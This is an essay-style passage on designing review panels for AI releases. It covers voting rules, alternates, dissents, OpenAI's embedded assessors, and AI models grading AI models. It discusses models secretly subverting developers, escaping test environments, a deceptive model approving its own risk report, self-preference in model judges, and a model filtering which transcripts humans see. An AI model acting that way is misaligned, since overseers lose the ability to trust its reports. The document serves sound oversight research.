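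In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model (*Convicting the Innocent*, 1998), juries that must be unanimous to convict can convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority, and making the jury larger doesn't eliminate the problem.

Their result is limited because, in the five-person example, the reviewer should set her own findings aside only if she thinks an unsafe release is less than about 13 times as bad as a needless delay. Unanimity is too strict a rule in that same range. Panel members who share the goals that justify unanimity therefore have no reason to vote against their own findings.

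Jurors in the model also can't talk to each other before voting. Coughlan (2000) showed that a straw poll before the vote can solve the problem if the jurors want the same things, since they can report their findings honestly and then all vote on the combined evidence. Written judgements before a discussion serve the same purpose. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Many participants did vote against their own evidence under the unanimity rule, but contrary to the theory's prediction, larger groups didn't convict the innocent more often.

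A more practical objection is that unanimity gives a veto to the most stubborn member, who may have prejudged the case or have a tie to a competitor. The developer can also concentrate its pressure on her, since it needs to win over only one person.

For releases near a danger threshold, requiring four votes out of five seems a reasonable compromise. The panel could also let any one member delay a release for a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, by describing a specific flaw that someone could check. This would let a member who had found a hole in the monitoring system make the others look at it, without letting anyone delay a release over a vague worry.

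### Ties, missing votes and alternates

A panel's rules should also specify what happens if it can't decide. In 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, America's energy regulator, split 2–2 on new rules for the country's largest electricity market. The new rules took effect anyway, because by law such a proposal goes ahead if the commission doesn't act within 60 days.

An AI developer could create the same default by accident. If its contract lets it release a model unless the panel objects within 30 days, a tied vote allows the release. The time limit also gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence late. For a dangerous model, a tie should block release, and any time limit should start only when the panel confirms it has received the evidence it asked for.

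Abstentions can change the result too. Suppose one member of a panel of five is recused and another abstains. Release then needs two of the three remaining votes if the rule is a majority of votes cast, but all three if the rule is a majority of the whole panel. Under the first rule, missing votes can lower the number needed for release, so a developer could gain by getting a critic removed shortly before the vote.

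Alternates avoid much of this trouble. In US federal criminal trials, alternate jurors hear the evidence with the other jurors and take over if one has to leave. If that happens after deliberations have begun, the judge must tell the jury to start them over.

An AI panel could likewise appoint alternates at the outset, give them the same documents and have them write their own judgements. The panel should fix in advance the order in which they take over, so that nobody can choose a replacement after seeing how the case is going. A fixed order would have prevented Justice Benjamin in West Virginia from picking the substitutes for two colleagues who had withdrawn. Alternates also need to have the same expertise as the members they might replace, since a statistician can't stand in for the only virologist.

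Evaluators also need alternates for their own teams. Apollo Research removes from an assessment anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being assessed. In a team of six, this could easily remove the only person who understands some part of the work. Alternates cost money and increase the number of people who know a developer's secrets, so for minor reviews it may be enough to agree on an alternate in advance and call on them only if necessary.

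### Publishing dissents

A published verdict is more useful if it includes the vote. In the earlier example, three independent approvals lowered a reader's estimate that a system was unsafe from 20% to about 2%. If the same reviewers had voted 2–1 to approve, she should have lowered her estimate only to about 10%. If the panel announces only that it approved the system, she can't tell which estimate to use. A written dissent also gives outsiders a specific objection to test.

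But signed dissents expose the dissenter to retaliation. The European Union's Court of Justice publishes no dissents and keeps its judges' votes secret. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms, and a government that knew how a judge had voted could punish her by not renominating her. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, argue that an international court can't fully combine independent judges, reappointment and published individual votes.

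AI evaluators who hope the developer will invite them back have the same conflict of interest as judges who hope for reappointment. If a panel publishes how each member voted, its members should therefore serve terms that the developer can't renew or cut short. Without such terms, the panel could publish the vote count and unsigned dissents, though on a panel of three the developer would often guess who wrote them.

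### OpenAI's four assessors

In a September 2026 open letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators asked developers to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and skills. The signatories also wanted developers to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees.

Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

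| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); separately, the monitoring of models | Second assessment agreed only in outline |
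| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

This meets the first half of the letter's request quite well. Four organisations will notice more kinds of problem than one, and ITPro quotes OpenAI's hope that several will bring "diverse expertise and approaches".

But the four assessors aren't a panel. A panel's members judge the same question, so one can correct another's mistake. If METR misreads the evidence from the training run, Transluce won't find out, because it is looking at something else. Suppose a model's safety depends on four separate questions, and each assessor answers one of them with a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 24%, compared with 38% if a panel of three answered each question.

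Dividing the work also leaves few chances for the kind of disagreement that the letter recommends publishing. Two evaluators who answer different questions can both be right, even if their reports seem to conflict.

The assessors' different terms would make their reports hard to combine, even where their subjects overlap. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Some variation makes sense, since studying a model's internal workings requires different access from reviewing a set of tests. But if one evaluator could interview the engineers and another couldn't, a reader wouldn't know whether they disagreed about the same evidence or had seen different evidence.

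OpenAI also has some control over who does the work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it embeds, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but the arrangement resembles an arbitration in which only one side can strike names from the list. Transluce could reduce this concern by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected on each of the three grounds.

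### Turning four assessors into a panel

OpenAI could put at least three reviewers on each of the one or two questions where a mistake would do the most harm, without having every assessor repeat all of the others' work.

Some of the subjects are already closely related. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that was planning to subvert its developer. METR has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. All three could probably judge whether the monitors would notice an agent working against its instructions.

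Panel members would need the same model version, transcripts and right to question staff. Each would write a verdict before seeing the others', and then they would compare the flaws they had found and vote under a rule they had already published. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. That would help a panel, which can vote on a claim such as "our monitors would catch this" but can't sensibly vote on whether training went well.

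Goodfire would be better as a witness than as a voting member. It is helping OpenAI debug its training runs, so it might have to judge a system it had helped improve, and it has also taken investment from Anthropic. The other three would still share an important tie to OpenAI, which chose them all. At least one member should come from another source, such as a list kept by a government institute.

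Even a smaller overlap would help readers estimate how many cases the reviewers missed. Suppose METR and Apollo separately read the same 1,000 transcripts. METR finds 30 in which a model misbehaved, Apollo finds 25, and 15 of these are the same, so together they have found 40. METR caught 15 of Apollo's 25, or 60%, which suggests that it catches about 60% of all such cases. If so, there are about 50 cases in total, and both teams missed about ten. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and checking how many turn up in a second. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same subtle cases, which is likely if they use similar methods. But it would still give readers a minimum, which they can't get from four separate reports on four different subjects.

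The agreements would have to change before a panel could report publicly on the models that matter most, which are those used only internally. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Until OpenAI loosens this restriction, a panel that included Transluce could publish its verdict, votes and any dissents on released models, but would have to give those on internal-only models to that committee alone.

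## Can AI models review AI models?

Nobody can read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so developers have models do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic looked for more cases of its models getting out of test environments, a simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Reading them at a minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. This is only moderately reassuring, because a grader that catches half of all incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16.

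A model can't own shares in the developer or be offered a job there. But it may judge text like its own too leniently. The developer that trained it also chooses it for the task, writes its instructions and decides whether to publish its findings.

### Claude's review of its own risk assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August ends its chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims of their own) with a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The chapter is mainly about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and the reviewer was an instance of Mythos 5.

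According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Claude access to internal Slack channels, documents and its codebase, and asked whether the draft chapter misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models"), then called the chapter candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic believed internally.

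Claude also had criticisms, which Anthropic published. Claude thought one passage was too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Its second objection was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative of the period, although a summary could have left out the sensitive details. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes a third objection, about why Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Claude attributed the change to other developers' systems. Anthropic replied that this went a little too far, since some of the uncertainty came from incidents with its own models. Anthropic accepted the criticisms overall and added some caveats to the chapter.

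Outside human reviewers checked the same chapter with much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They published it for METR in October, two months after the report came out. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. METR had far more access for the review it published in November, but that review covered a different chapter, on automated research.

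Claude's favourable verdict is very weak evidence that Claude is safe. Suppose a trustworthy model would approve a draft like this one 90% of the time. A model hiding dangerous aims would also want people to believe the draft, so it would approve at least as often, and its approval shouldn't lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Claude's criticisms are more useful because Anthropic's staff can check them. They can find out whether the data mechanism failed, whatever Claude's reasons for mentioning it.

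Anthropic's question suited an AI reviewer fairly well, because comparing a draft with thousands of internal messages is mostly fact-checking, and a person could follow up each discrepancy. But Claude also called "low" a defensible rating for the risk from misalignment, which is a judgement about itself that nobody can check in the same way.

### Rating how much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work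 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic based the index on Slack and other work records, and said in its announcement that its own models made the ratings. AI worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the research, but most tasks were at AL3, just below the "leads" level, so the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters a lot. If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks, a true figure of about 19% would be reported as 26%. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, because the rater would probably have promoted some tasks in February too, unless Anthropic changed the rater in between.

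Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could produce a similar index and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Nobody appears to have published a third-party validation of Anthropic's 26% figure.

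METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't show who led each task. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that people may not be reliable judges of AI's contribution either.

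A better check would be to have people from outside the company rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 200 tasks, they could estimate what share of tasks Claude leads, to within about six percentage points. They could also see whether their disagreements with Claude were mostly at the AL3 boundary.

### What people see after a model has filtered the evidence

When a model searches records for misuse, people often check only what it flags. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges for harmful biology. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, and The Next Web reports that all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke the models. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly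 chosen deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged reveals false alarms but not what it missed. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't help much, because serious misuse is very rare. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be one in 1,000, which would mean 133,000 missed exchanges. Staff would learn more by hiding a few hundred dangerous conversations among the real ones and counting how many the model finds.

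### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to it in 2024 by showing that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models also favoured their own text more strongly. Those models are long out of date, but later studies have found the same tendency in newer ones.

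The gap between the scores a model gives itself and the scores it gives other models can reflect bias or a real difference in quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 seemed to give their own answers higher scores, but warned that this could happen without bias if the other models' answers were worse. To separate bias from quality, a researcher needs an independent measure of quality, such as human scores.

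*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each score a model gives itself with a "gold judgement", a stand-in for the answer's real quality. If a model gives its own answer 85 out of 100 and the gold judgement is 80, the five extra points count as self-preference. The method is only as reliable as the gold judgements. People can supply these for short answers, but experts may disagree about the right score for a long safety case.

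Another approach is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank other models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did, which shows that a model can favour its own answers without ranking them first.

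Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges seem to favor the kind of answer they would write, so a developer can't solve the problem by removing model names from transcripts.

More precise grading instructions don't solve it either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites work by Pombal and colleagues (2026) in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the cause in 12 models that graded answers against lists of criteria, measuring bias with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. A preference for predictable text didn't fully explain the bias on coding problems, where the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable answers. On medical conversations, it was only 1.03 among such answers. Bias was stronger when a judge recognised its own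 work, with a ratio of 1.88 on coding problems. It also grew with the length of the answer in both subjects, perhaps because longer answers are harder to evaluate. This is a bad sign for reviews of agents' transcripts, which can be very long.

These findings apply more directly to Claude's search of Claude transcripts, which are the model's own output, than to its review of the Risk Report, which is the company's argument about the model. Nobody seems to have tested whether models are more lenient towards safety cases about themselves. Planting flaws in safety cases would test this, as it would for human reviewers, by showing whether each model misses more of the flaws in its own developer's cases.

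### Panels of model judges

If each model favours itself, one remedy is to combine models from different companies. Verga and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), and found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. If one of three judges adds six points when scoring its own answers and the other two add nothing, the average is only two points too high, and the median may not change.

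Using several AI judges helps only with errors the judges don't share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%. Some of this agreement comes from models being related, as with two Llama models that agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

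Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. They also found that model judges favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge from another company may therefore be biased towards Claude because it makes similar mistakes.

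Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The models' agreement exposed flaws in some of these questions.

A more recent study is too small to settle how much the leading companies' current models have in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three Claude models 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. But there were few such cases, and not all the comparisons were statistically significant. Asking one model the same question five times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of five, because it reduces the effect of random variation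 between attempts but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Consider two judges who each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among the wrong options, they are wrong in about one in 49 of the cases where they agree. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they are wrong in one in 11 of the cases where they agree. Agreement can be even less reliable for yes-or-no safety verdicts, because two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer.

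### What recusal would mean for a model

The evidence for barring a model from grading itself is fairly strong, at least when a decision depends on the score. The case for barring it from grading other models in its family is less clear. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as they favoured their own, but the family figure included each judge's ratings of itself, so it can't show whether a model also favours its relatives. A better reason for barring relatives is that two models with similar training may overlook the same flaw.

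An older model may also be an unreliable judge of its successor if the developer used it to score the successor's answers during training. The successor has then learned to produce answers that the older model scores highly, so its high marks afterwards may show only that the training worked. The August Risk Report used a similar arrangement. Mythos 5 reviewed a chapter that also covered the more capable Model 2, but it was judging the company's text rather than Model 2's answers.

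A simple rule based on company names would miss pairs like the Google and Writer models. A review body could instead test candidate graders on cases with known flaws and reject any pair that misses too many of the same flaws. This is easier than testing human evaluators, because a model can grade hundreds of cases in a day. The cases would have to be new and varied, because the models may have seen old ones in training.

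### When the best grader is the model under review

The main objection to recusal is that the model under review is often the strongest grader available. A weaker model may not follow what a stronger one was doing in a long transcript. Anthropic would also have good reason not to let a rival's model read its Slack messages and code. If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, replacing Claude with an equally strong competitor may add less independence than expected.

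But models are not scarce in the way human experts are, because a developer can run a second model without giving up the first. Suppose Claude reports 72% of the serious problems in its own transcripts and a weaker model from another company reports 60%. These are the same rates as for the conflicted specialist and the generalist in the earlier example. If the models' misses are independent and people look at everything that either one flags, the two together catch 89%. If the weaker model misses everything that Claude misses, they still catch 72%. Using both also gives people more false alarms to read. To protect its secrets, a developer could run another company's openly downloadable model on its own computers, although such models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

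This works for finding problems but not for clearing a model, since a second grader doesn't make Claude's approval of itself more convincing. A panel could treat the model under review as a witness without a vote, like the expert with unsold shares, and have people or unrelated models decide how serious each problem is. Human time would still be the limit. Mint reports that Anthropic's routine monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. If Claude chooses those 50, its bias can affect the outcome even without a vote, so people should choose some of the transcripts.
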